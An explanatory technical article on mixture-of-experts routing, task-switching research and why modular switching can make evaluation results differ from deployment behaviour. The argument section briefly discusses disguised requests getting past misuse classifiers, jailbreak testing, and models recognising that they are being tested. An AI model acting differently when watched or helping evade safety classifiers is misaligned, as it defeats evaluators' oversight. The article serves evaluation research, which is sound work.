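# Learned module switching and the gap between evaluation and deployment behaviour

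## What module switching is and why it matters for testing

In module switching, a learned rule selects which parts of an AI system process a given input. A language model that works this way may have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network) but use fewer than a twentieth of them on any one word, and it may use a different set for the next word.

Developers use module switching mostly to save money, because they can enlarge the system without running all of it on every input. It also complicates testing. *Evaluation* means running a system on prepared inputs and scoring the results, usually before release. *Deployment* means ordinary use, with whatever inputs people choose. Evaluators use test results to predict behaviour in deployment, assuming that the system they tested is the one people will use. Module switching can make that assumption false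 even when the files on the server are identical, because the modules that did most of the computation in testing may do little of it in deployment.

A *module* is any part of a system that runs on only some inputs or does a distinct job. The definition is broad because modules range in size from a small block inside one layer of a network to a complete model.

### Experts and routers

The best-documented modules sit inside the layers of large language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and represent each token as a long list of numbers, x. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately. In a *dense model*, every token goes through the same feed-forward network and uses all of its parameters.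 A *mixture-of-experts (MoE) model* has many feed-forward networks, called *experts*, side by side in a layer, and a small learned function, the *router*, picks only a few of them to process each token.

ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, set out the calculation. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers p that add up to one. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest values (*top-k routing*) and adds up their outputs, each with a weight g:

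$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}(p)} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

E_i(x) is the output of expert i. In the simplest version, g_i is just p_i. Many recent models divide each p_i by the total for the chosen experts, so that the weights add up to one. ElKady and colleagues explain that without this step, the layer's output would be very small for a token whose probabilities are spread thinly over many experts, because most of the probability would be assigned to experts that never ran.

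For example, in a layer with four experts and k = 2, the router might give the experts scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 for the token "bank" at the end of "She rowed the boat to the bank". The softmax turns these scores into about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Only experts 1 and 2 run, because they have the two highest scores. After rescaling, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). The model adds this output to the token's list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, where another router with its own matrix selects experts again.

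If the same token comes at the end of "She paid the cheque into the bank", the attention steps have mixed in different neighbours, so x is different, and the scores might be −1.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.1. Experts 3 and 2 then run, and expert 1, which had nearly three-quarters of the weight in the other sentence, does not. The numbers are invented, but ElKady and colleagues note that real routers send the same word to different experts in different contexts. The selection is also abrupt. If two experts have almost equal scores at the cut-off, a tiny change in x drops one and brings in the other at a weight well above zero.

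Real models vary this design. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in each such layer. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router replaces the softmax with a sigmoid function, adds a correction to each expert's score and takes the top 16. Two further "shared" experts run on every token regardless of the router's scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another large Chinese model, has some layers with no learned choice. Lockwood's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the first three as using hash routing, in which a fixed formula assigns experts from the token's identity, so "bank" gets the same experts in every sentence.

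ElKady and colleagues stress that there is no ready-made "code expert" or "reasoning expert", and that roles develop from the training data, the routing rule and the size of the experts. Developers don't assign these roles, but they do have to intervene to keep all the experts in use, because an unconstrained router sends most tokens to the few that happened to do well early in training, and the others never learn much. The usual remedy is a penalty on uneven use. But experts that are used evenly over a vast training set can still be used very unevenly on a test suite, which is often about as small and narrow as a set of three hundred chemistry questions.

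### Which models of 2026 use experts

The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are mixtures of experts. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active for each token. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active. The number of experts per model has grown quickly. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral, an earlier open model that picks 2 experts out of 8. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 896.

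A model's size doesn't determine whether it is dense or MoE. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models of both kinds in Google's open Gemma 4 family, and Raschka compares two of them in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The MoE model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion per token, because each MoE layer uses 8 of its 128 experts plus one shared expert. The dense model uses all of its 31 billion parameters. The two score 82.6 and 85.2 respectively on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Such close scores are little guide to how differently the models produce their answers, and a benchmark average doesn't show whether the MoE model used all its experts or a third of them.

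Less is known about the closed models. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were sparse mixtures of experts. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Anthropic does not disclose the architecture of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched in June 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether concerns about experts apply to these two models, though they know a good deal about another kind of switching in the same product.

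### Switching at other scales

A dense model can switch too, in a looser sense. The textbook feed-forward network computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A unit whose value is negative therefore contributes nothing to the output for that token. The network still computes every unit, so it saves no work, but different inputs leave different units at zero. If a cluster of units tends to be active together on one kind of input and inactive on the rest, it acts like an expert, although no router selects it. Such a cluster is harder to study than an expert because a researcher first has to work out which units belong to it.

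Adapters are larger modules. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a finished model, often without changing the original weights. One system can hold several adapters and choose among them based on the input. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists a design of this kind, LoRA-MoE, which has four experts and updates under 1% of the model's parameters.

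Whole models can also be modules. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its likely difficulty, the tools it needs and any preference the user has stated. Claude Fable 5 switches models when classifiers, which are separate AI systems that Anthropic added to screen for misuse, flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. A weaker model then answers instead. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

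Fable is a useful case because its modules are so large that evaluators can find out which one answered, and several have published counts of how often each did. Experts inside a layer may not behave like Fable's modules, but the same reasoning about testing applies at every scale.

### The argument

The concern about testing runs as follows.

1. The context selects which modules run.
2. The context differs between evaluation and deployment.
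3. The modules differ in the behaviour that matters.
4. The tests miss selections that matter in deployment.
5. So the results of the tests may not carry over to deployment.

The first premise holds by construction wherever a router reads the context, although hash-routed layers are an exception. Context here includes more than the user's prompt. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. A test that uses only a short prompt doesn't include this other text.

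The second premise requires test prompts to differ from real ones in features that the selection rule responds to. Test prompts always differ in some respect, but the rule may not respond to a difference in spelling or length. For Fable 5 the relevant difference is clear. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on attempts to test the model independently, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded the weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index. The figure was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. At another firm, Vals AI, Fable refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. Kimi (2026), which tested Fable as a rival to K3, reports fallbacks on 35% of tasks in one coding benchmark. Anthropic's figure of under 5% counts sessions rather than tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the rates vary widely even among the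 test suites.

The selection rule can also change while users' requests stay the same. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless questions through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. An evaluation from June therefore describes a mix of models that biology users no longer get.

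The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which has to be checked empirically for each system. In Fable the two modules differ by design, since the fallback model was chosen because it is less capable. Experts within a layer may barely differ. ElKady and colleagues point out that experts with equal traffic can still learn redundant functions. Swapping experts that compute nearly the same thing is harmless. Any difference must also affect the behaviour being tested. One expert might be better at French grammar and another at punctuation, with no effect on whether the model helps with a cyberattack.

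The fourth premise concerns the test suite. In one test from Anthropic's launch material, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards. A request disguised well enough to get past the classifiers reaches the stronger model, and the test included no selections of that kind. Anthropic looked for them separately. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a general method of defeating the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours, while the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The first test alone would have given Anthropic a perfect score but no information about the selections that matter most to an attacker.

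The premises support only the conclusion that evaluation results may fail to carry over to deployment. The size of the gap depends on how much the use of each module changes and how differently the modules behave, two factors that a little algebra can separate.

### Usage shift and within-module shift

Suppose that exactly one module handles each input. Let u_m be the share of evaluation inputs that module m handles, and f_m the share of those on which it fails, where "failure" is whatever the test is about: a wrong answer, a lie, help with a weapon. Write u′_m and f′_m for the same quantities in deployment. The overall failure rates are

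$$F = \sum_m u_m f_m, \qquad F' = \sum_m u'_m f'_m$$

Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract the sum of u′_m f_m, which is the failure rate the system would have if only the use of the modules had changed:

$$F' - F = \sum_m (u'_m - u_m)\, f_m \;+\; \sum_m u'_m\,(f'_m - f_m)$$

The left-hand sum is the contribution of *usage shift*, a change between evaluation and deployment in how often each module runs. The right-hand sum is the contribution of *within-module shift*, a change in how often each module fails when it runs.

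Suppose a system has two modules, A and B. In evaluation, A fails 0.1% of the time and B fails 5% of the time, and B runs on 1% of the tests. In deployment, B runs on 10% of inputs.

| Situation | Share of inputs to B | A fails | B fails | Whole system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 1% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.149% |
| Deployment, usage shift only | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Deployment, both shifts | 10% | 0.1% | 20% | 2.09% |

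In the middle row, the system fails four times as often as in the tests, although neither module has become worse. The increased use of B adds 0.09 × 5% = 0.45 percentage points to the failure rate, while the reduced use of A subtracts 0.009. If B also fails on 20% of the inputs that real users send it, rather than 5%, the within-module term adds another 0.10 × 15% = 1.5 points, and the system fails fourteen times as often as in the tests.

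Usage shift requires both the second and third premises. If every module failed at the same rate, the left-hand sum would be that rate times the total change in shares, which is zero because the shares add up to one in both evaluation and deployment. Usage shift can also make the system look worse in testing than it will be for users, if the test suite uses the weaker module more than deployment does.

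An evaluator who knows each module's failure rate from the tests, and how often each module runs in deployment, can correct for usage shift with a weighted average. In the example, this would have predicted the 0.59% failure rate without any new tests. But B's failure rate is hard to estimate, because a suite of 1,000 inputs would use B only about ten times, and the chance that all ten runs succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Reweighting can't correct for within-module shift. For that, evaluators need test inputs that resemble the ones B will receive in deployment.

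The correction also requires a record of which module ran. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s testing software, records which model produced each response.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to try the split on real results. On SRE Bench, one of the firm's harder benchmarks for the model, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 passes), or 10.69% (28 passes) with every assisted task counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 on its own passed 28 of 67 tasks, or 42%, while 32 of the 195 assisted tasks passed, or 16%. If Anthropic narrowed the classifiers so that fallbacks touched 20% of the tasks instead of 74%,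 and both pass rates stayed the same, the score would rise to about 37% with no change to either model. The pass rates would probably change, though, because the classifiers sort tasks by content, and the tasks they released to Fable might well be harder or easier than the 67 it had already handled alone. Narrowing the classifiers would then cause a within-module shift as well as the usage shift.

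When both shifts happen at once, part of the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. In the bottom row of the table, the within-module term is 1.5 points because the formula weights B's deterioration by B's 10% share of deployment use. If the formula used B's 1% evaluation share instead, the same deterioration would count for 0.15 points, and the remaining 1.35 would move to the usage term. Both methods are arithmetically correct, but weighting by deployment use has the advantage that the usage term then contains only failure rates that an evaluator could have measured beforehand.

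The results also depend on what counts as one module. In an MoE model many experts process each token, so the "module" in the formula has to be a whole selection of experts, such as an expert path (the sequence of experts a token passes through across all layers) or a group of similar paths. There are far too many paths to test one by one, but grouping them coarsely can make a usage shift between parts of a module look like a within-module shift. Suppose that B has two parts, one failing 1% of the time and the other 21%, and that the worse part handles 20% of B's inputs in the tests. B then fails 5% of the time. If the worse part handles 95% of B's inputs in deployment, B fails 20% of the time, as in the bottom row, although neither part's failure rate has changed.

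At the other extreme, an evaluator who treats a whole system as one module will find no usage shift, and the entire gap between evaluation and deployment will count as within-module shift. Dense models show such gaps too, and some causes, such as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could produce either kind of shift. Dividing a dense model into modules is useful only if training produces parts inside it that switch on and off with the task.

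## How trained networks learn to switch between tasks

Training can produce parts that switch on and off depending on the task, even in a network with no router. It can also produce a system whose response to an input depends on the previous task, an effect psychologists have long measured in people.

Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a predictable switch between simple cognitive tasks*, showed people pairs of characters and had them classify either the digit as odd or even or the letter as a consonant or a vowel. The task changed on every second trial (every fourth in the last experiment), so participants always knew which one was next, but they were still slower after each change. A longer pause before the next pair reduced this *switch cost*, but even 1.2 seconds of preparation left a large delay, which appeared only on the first trial of the new task. Monsell's later review, *Task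 switching* (2003), adds that people usually make more errors as well. It attributes the cost partly to the time people need to reconfigure for the new task and partly to carry-over from the old one.

A language model needs no time to reconfigure between tasks, since it does about the same amount of computation for every token. Carry-over from the earlier task is more plausible, because the earlier text stays in the model's input.

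### Clusters of units that serve particular tasks

In 2019 a team of neuroscientists trained a single network on 20 tasks of the kind that experimenters give to monkeys. The network had 256 recurrent units, meaning that it processed its input step by step and fed their activity back in at each step. In the "Go" task the correct response was to point towards a stimulus, in "Anti" to point away from it, and in the decision tasks to point towards the stronger of two stimuli. A separate input for each task indicated when that task was current. The team mixed the tasks at random during training and did not assign units to tasks.

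To see which units served which tasks, the team measured *task variance* (TV), which is how much a unit's activity varies across the different stimuli within one task. A unit that stays at the same level whatever the stimulus has a task variance of zero. For two tasks A and B, the *fractional task variance* of unit i is

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) - \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) + \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

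A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores 0.8, so it is used mostly for A. A score near −1 means the unit is used mostly for B, and a score near zero means it is used about equally for both. The units fell into about 15 clusters, each selective for its own subset of tasks. The clusters corresponded more to steps shared by several tasks than to whole tasks. For example, one cluster was active both when the network compared two stimuli directly and when it had to remember the first.

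A cluster can be active in a task without contributing to it, so the team also ran a *lesion test*, silencing each cluster in turn and measuring performance on all 20 tasks again. The clearest case involved two decision tasks that present the same two kinds of stimulus but each require the network to ignore a different kind. One group of units was active mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Silencing the first group destroyed performance on the first task and left the other decision tasks intact, while silencing the shared group damaged all of them. The connections show how the network switched. The input that signalled the second task silenced the first group through strong negative weights, and the first and second groups also inhibited each other.

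An evaluator whose test suite omitted the first task would have found nothing wrong with the network after the first lesion. A fault in the shared group would have been much easier to find, because it affects every decision task.

But clusters don't always form. The team trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its activity, mattered most. Over 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh (which keeps activity between −1 and 1) or a variant of it had only two, the fewest the clustering method could return. This seemed to show that tanh networks have no modules.

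Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that this reading confuses units with functions. In a network of two units, for example, task A might use the sum of their activities and task B the difference. Both units would be active in both tasks, and silencing either one would harm both. But removing only the sum would disable task A and leave task B intact, so the network's two modules are the sum and the difference rather than the individual units.

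Saha and colleagues trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the tasks and tried to separate Anti from one of the decision tasks. They looked first for separate sets of units, then for separate directions after rotating the space of activity, and then for directions that need not be at right angles. For each division, they removed one part at a time and scored the *double dissociation*, which is high if removing each task's part harms only that task.

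| Network | Average size of FTV | Units specialised for one task | Score, single units | Score, rotated directions | Score, any linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.74 | 74% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.39 | 30% | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Even searching for the best assignment of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So the tanh networks have separable functions, though less cleanly separated than in the softplus networks, and the single-unit measure does not detect them. Anti and the decision task were easy to separate because they share no computation, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that overlap. Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models, but their evidence there is mainly which sentences lie close together in each subspace, which is weaker than evidence of damage to a task.

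Brains seem to mix the two arrangements. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded from monkeys that switched among three related tasks and found that the monkeys' brains reused the same subspaces of neural activity in different ways across the tasks.

A log of active units will not reveal modules of this kind, which is a problem for testing. Every unit in the tanh network is active in both tasks, so the log could look the same before and after a switch that changed the whole computation.

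### How weights and gates come to divide the work

The 2019 network received the identity of each task as an input. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, took that input away. Their model is small enough to analyse exactly:

$$y = \sum_p c^p\, W^p x$$

Each W^p is a matrix of weights, called a *student*, and each c^p is a single number, called its *gate*, which scales the student's contribution to the output. The formula looks like the one for an MoE layer, but no router computes the gates from x. Training adjusts both the gates and the weights directly by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

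The main experiment has two students and two tasks. Each task is a fixed matrix, the *teacher*, that determines the correct output for any input x. The tasks alternate in blocks, and the input does not show which one is active, so the only evidence of a task change is a sudden rise in error.

The algebra reduces to a small system in which each student is a pair of numbers, w^p, recording how much of teacher 1 and teacher 2 it reproduces. Write ε for the correct output minus the actual one. Then

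$$\tau_w \frac{d w^p}{dt} = c^p\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tau_c \frac{d c^p}{dt} = w^p \cdot \varepsilon \;-\; \text{(penalty term)}$$

where τ_w and τ_c set the pace of learning, with smaller values meaning faster change. A student learns in proportion to how far its gate is open. A gate moves according to how well its student's knowledge would reduce the current error.

Suppose a model has just finished a block of task 1, whose correct output is (1, 0), and now moves to task 2, whose correct output is (0, 1). If the students have specialised, student 1 is (1, 0) with its gate at 1, and student 2 is (0, 1) with its gate at 0. The model's output is still (1, 0), so the error is (−1, 1). This error pushes gate 1 down and gate 2 up, each at rate 1. The gates swap, the weights barely move, and the model keeps what it learned about task 1. Sandbrink and colleagues call this the *flexible regime*.

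Suppose instead that both students are (1, 0) and both gates are at 0.5. The output and the error are the same as before, but no setting of the gates can produce (0, 1), because neither student has learned any of task 2. In this *forgetful regime*, both students have to change their weights, which erases task 1, and the model must learn task 1 again when it returns.

In the early blocks, both students realign with whichever teacher is active and lose what they learned from the previous one, while the gates mostly drift. Small differences between the students then reinforce themselves. The student with the more open gate learns more of the current task, and the better it matches that task, the faster its gate responds the next time the task appears. A closed gate protects its student from being overwritten. After enough blocks, the model adapts to each change faster than to the last one, as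 people do with practice.

The loop takes hold only under three conditions. The gates need a penalty that keeps them positive and their total near one, so that opening one tends to close the other. They must also change faster than the weights. Sandbrink and colleagues derive how much of its specialisation a fully specialised model keeps during a switch:

$$\bar w = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\tau_c}{\tau_w}\,(1 - \bar c^{\,2})}$$

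Here w̄ measures how different the students are (1 means fully specialised) and c̄ is the difference between the gates. Halfway through a switch, c̄ is zero, and w̄ falls to 0.71 if the gates and weights change equally fast. With the values in the main simulation, τ_c = 0.03 and τ_w = 1.3, w̄ falls only to 0.994. The gates don't need to change faster than the weights when the tasks have enough dimensions.

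The third condition is that the blocks are long enough. With total training held fixed, longer blocks produced more specialisation, although one would expect a long block of task 2 to undo the effects of a long block of task 1.

A network can learn to switch between tasks without built-in gates. When Sandbrink and colleagues applied the same penalty and a faster learning rate to the second layer of an ordinary two-layer linear network, the first layer divided into task-specific groups and the second layer learned to select among them. They also attached the gated model to an image network that switched between naming handwritten digits normally and under a scrambled scheme, in which a 4 counts as a 2 and a 7 as an 8. The combined network soon recovered its accuracy after each switch, whereas a version without the constraints had to relearn each time.

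*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy et al., 2022) suggests how language models could reach the flexible regime even though developers don't usually train them on long blocks of a single task. Its network classified an image of a blob by horizontal position in one task and vertical position in the other, and an input indicated which task to do. When trained on a random mixture, an ordinary ReLU network learned both tasks perfectly, and about 20% of its hidden units served only one of them. When trained in blocks, the same network ignored the task input and forgot the first task. Blocks help when nothing in the input identifies the task, but a network that receives a task cue can learn from a mixture. Language-model training is closer to the mixture, because the text usually gives some indication of the task.

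### Inferring the task, and getting it wrong

Text rarely specifies the task as clearly as a dedicated input does, so a network may have to identify which situation it is in (*contextual inference*) before it can select the right computation.

Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, built a system that does this explicitly. One part keeps a probability for each possible context z, such as "wait", "remember" or "respond". The other is a recurrent network with a separate set of weights for each context, and it blends them according to those probabilities:

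$$W_t = \sum_z p_t(z)\, W_z$$

The blend helps when a new task recombines familiar contexts. After training on three related tasks, the system reached about 83% accuracy on a fourth within 40 trials, while three other methods reached only 53% to 64% after 512 trials.

The probabilities depend on the past as well as the present. In a simplified form, the system updates them at each step by

$$p_t(z) \;\propto\; p(s_t \mid z)\, \sum_{z'} p(z \mid z')\, p_{t-1}(z')$$

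where s_t is the current input and p(z | z′) is the chance of moving from context z′ to context z. Suppose there are two contexts, old and new, and that a context persists from one step to the next 90% of the time. An input arrives that is three times as likely under the new context as under the old. With no history, and so even odds beforehand, the system would give the new context a probability of 75%. If it was 99% sure of the old context a moment earlier, the new one starts at about 11% and rises only to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one input can lead to opposite selections without any malfunction. Trusting the recent past is sensible when tasks usually continue, and it goes wrong just after they change.

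Some contexts can't be told apart from the input. Of two tasks used by Shan and colleagues, one requires a response towards a remembered direction and the other a response away from it, but their inputs look alike at the moment of response. The system gets them right only because it still receives the task's label. Without the label, it would have to guess, and a wrong guess would produce the opposite response.

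Flesch and colleagues tested the effect of carry-over by replacing the clean task signal with a running average that included earlier trials. Giving more weight to earlier trials made the trained network less accurate and increased the influence of the irrelevant position on its answers. The errors were concentrated on images for which the two tasks require different answers. With strong carry-over, the network applied a single compromise rule to both tasks instead of a separate rule to each. They applied the averaging during training, so the experiment shows what a network learns from a blurred signal, which is somewhat different from how a well-trained network behaves when the signal misleads it during use.

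The pattern of errors is still useful for test design. If the two tasks require the same answer to an input, a network that selects the wrong task will still answer correctly. A network that selected the wrong task every time would therefore get a perfect score on a test suite made up of such inputs.

### What the small networks leave out

Most of these networks receive a label that identifies the task, but users don't supply such labels. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports that image networks can also identify the task from a coloured rectangle in the picture, but acknowledges that context in real life is much richer. In a conversation, the context might consist of a system prompt, a tone and twenty earlier messages that suggest different tasks.

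The model of Sandbrink and colleagues needs no task labels, but its gates move only because the training procedure supplies the correct answers. A deployed language model normally gets no such correction, and its weights are fixed. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath, 2026) also studies switching through further training. Its added module cuts the time to adapt after a change of task from about 60 rounds of training to 31. Such results explain how specialised parts might form during training, but they can't establish how a finished model selects among its parts, or that a model with a trillion parameters has divided its work in the same way. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the routers of large MoE models respond to the task at all. Carry-over is easy to test directly in language models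 by changing the task in the middle of a conversation.

### Task switches inside a conversation

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four language models up to six turns of one task, with the correct answers filled in, followed by a question from a different task. Ideally, the earlier turns would make no difference. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions after six turns, compared with asking the same questions with no history.

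| Task in the earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16% | 0% | −1% | +33% |
| Summarising text | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |
| Questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |

Most switches hurt performance, but some helped, and the margins of error are wide. GPT-3.5's two falls had margins of 11 and 12 points. The effect also depends on the final task. When that task was to judge a film review, most changes were under 3%, and the largest was a fall of 5%. Gupta and colleagues found that the drop in performance did not correlate with the length of the earlier answers and correlated only weakly with how different the two tasks were.

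These models are now old, but Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) repeated the experiment in *Multimodal Task Interference* with four somewhat newer models that accept images. They also used a different baseline, comparing a history from another task with an equally long history from the same task. After five text-only turns, performance on an image task was 19% to 43% lower. When the switch was from images to text, performance was 1% to 8% lower. Changing the kind of reasoning made no significant difference, and changing the answer format mattered only for some models.

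The measured effect of switching tasks depends heavily on the baseline. Examples of the same task often help, so part of the fall that Kawarada and colleagues measured is the loss of that help. In the table, Mistral did 12% better at algebra after film reviews than with no history, but 16% worse than after algebra (1.12 / 1.33 = 0.84). A tester who wants to know how well an isolated prompt predicts behaviour in a conversation needs the comparison with no history, where the effects are smaller and less consistent.

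More recent work on long conversations supports the same conclusion, although most of it does not study a clean change of task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that, across eight models and four domains, spreading one task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Adding discussion that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered it by another 4.4 points, and all eight models showed this pattern. The strongest models were robust in coding but not in the other structured tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) likewise finds that a model's score on single prompts does not reliably predict its robustness over several turns.

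*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. In the real conversations it analyses, which often contain changes of topic and self-contained requests, models could often answer about as well with much less of the history. This suggests that earlier turns make little difference to quality for many ordinary requests. It also found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier replies, so errors and quirks of style spread into later ones.

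Safety, like accuracy, can vary over a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour, uses real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply breaks no requirement but a later one does. A test that stopped after the first reply would have passed all of these conversations. They were selected for this pattern, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

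Evaluators who send each prompt in a fresh conversation therefore measure only how a model behaves with no preceding task. Covering the other cases would take many tests, because a suite with 20 kinds of task has 380 ordered pairs of different tasks. The asymmetry between text and images means that results for a pair in one order are a poor guide to the reverse order. Testing random pairs would be a reasonable start, preferably with final questions that would have a different answer under the earlier task.

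These accuracy figures don't show what changed inside the model. Qwen3-VL, one of the four models Kawarada and colleagues tested, is a mixture of experts, and its performance on image tasks fell by 29% after five text-only turns. The earlier text may have led its routers to choose different experts (a usage shift), or the same experts may have done worse with that text in their input (a within-module shift). Distinguishing them would require a record of the routers' choices, but Kawarada and colleagues scored only the answers.

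## What mixture-of-experts routers respond to

Attention lets earlier text influence a router's choice of experts, but the design doesn't guarantee a large effect. Researchers found that in OpenMoE, an early open model, the token itself largely determined its experts, regardless of the surrounding text. If current models worked that way, a test suite with about the same vocabulary as real use would activate about the same experts, no matter how artificial the tests were. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found a clear effect of context in a newer model, and they suspect that OpenMoE was insufficiently trained.

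### Routing signatures

The simplest way to look for an effect of the task is to compare whole prompts. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, does this with a *routing signature*, a record of how often each expert in each layer ran on a prompt. If A counts the times that expert e in layer ℓ ran on prompt q, the signature is

$$s_{\ell,e}(q) = \frac{A_{\ell,e}(q)}{\sum_{e'} A_{\ell,e'}(q)}$$

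Dividing by the layer's total makes long and short prompts comparable. Avinash used OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers of 64 experts, so each signature has 1,024 numbers. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine similarity of their signatures in each layer, averaged over the layers. It is 1 if the prompts used every expert in the same proportions and 0 if they had no expert in common.

The study used 80 prompts, 20 each for coding, mathematics, story writing and factual questions. Average similarity was 0.84 between prompts in the same category and 0.62 between prompts in different categories. A simple classifier given only the signatures correctly categorised 92.5% of the prompts held back from its training, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The categories were hardest to tell apart in the early layers and easiest around layer 13.

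Avinash compared these results with two baselines. One shuffled the expert assignments within each layer, which removes any structure. The other simulated a router that picks experts at random but uses them evenly. Signatures from such a router are fairly similar because every expert runs about equally often on every prompt. Their similarity was lower than the real average within categories and higher than the real average across them, so balancing alone explains neither.

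Neither baseline controls for vocabulary, though. Even hash-routed layers, which ignore context, would probably give code and stories different signatures, because brackets are common in code and pronouns are common in stories. The stronger signal in deeper layers is some evidence against a pure vocabulary effect, since word identity should matter most near the input. But the study used one small model and a few dozen prompts, and Avinash did not intervene on the experts to test whether the differences affected the output.

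Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded routing in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of Python code. Of the 256 experts in each layer, the 64 busiest on prose and the 64 busiest on code had only about 10 in common, compared with the 16 expected by chance. On code, the half of the experts that were busiest on prose received 38% of the routers' weight, while the half that were busiest on code received 81%. Nearly every expert ran at least once on each kind of text, so an evaluator who tested this model only on prose could truthfully report that the tests had used nearly all the experts, even though many of those that matter most for code would have run only rarely.

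The difference between prose and code grew with depth here too, but not all models follow this pattern. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialisation, reports that DeepSeek-R1 increasingly separates subject areas towards its last layer, while in Qwen3-235B most areas separate in the middle layers and share experts again at the end.

### The same word in different contexts

Comparing the same word in two contexts controls for vocabulary. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in context and counted how many experts the two sentences shared at each layer. In all three models the overlap was lower when the meanings differed, most clearly in the middle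 layers. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-R1, but that model is bigger than the Mixtral models, has 256 experts per layer instead of 8, and was trained differently, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

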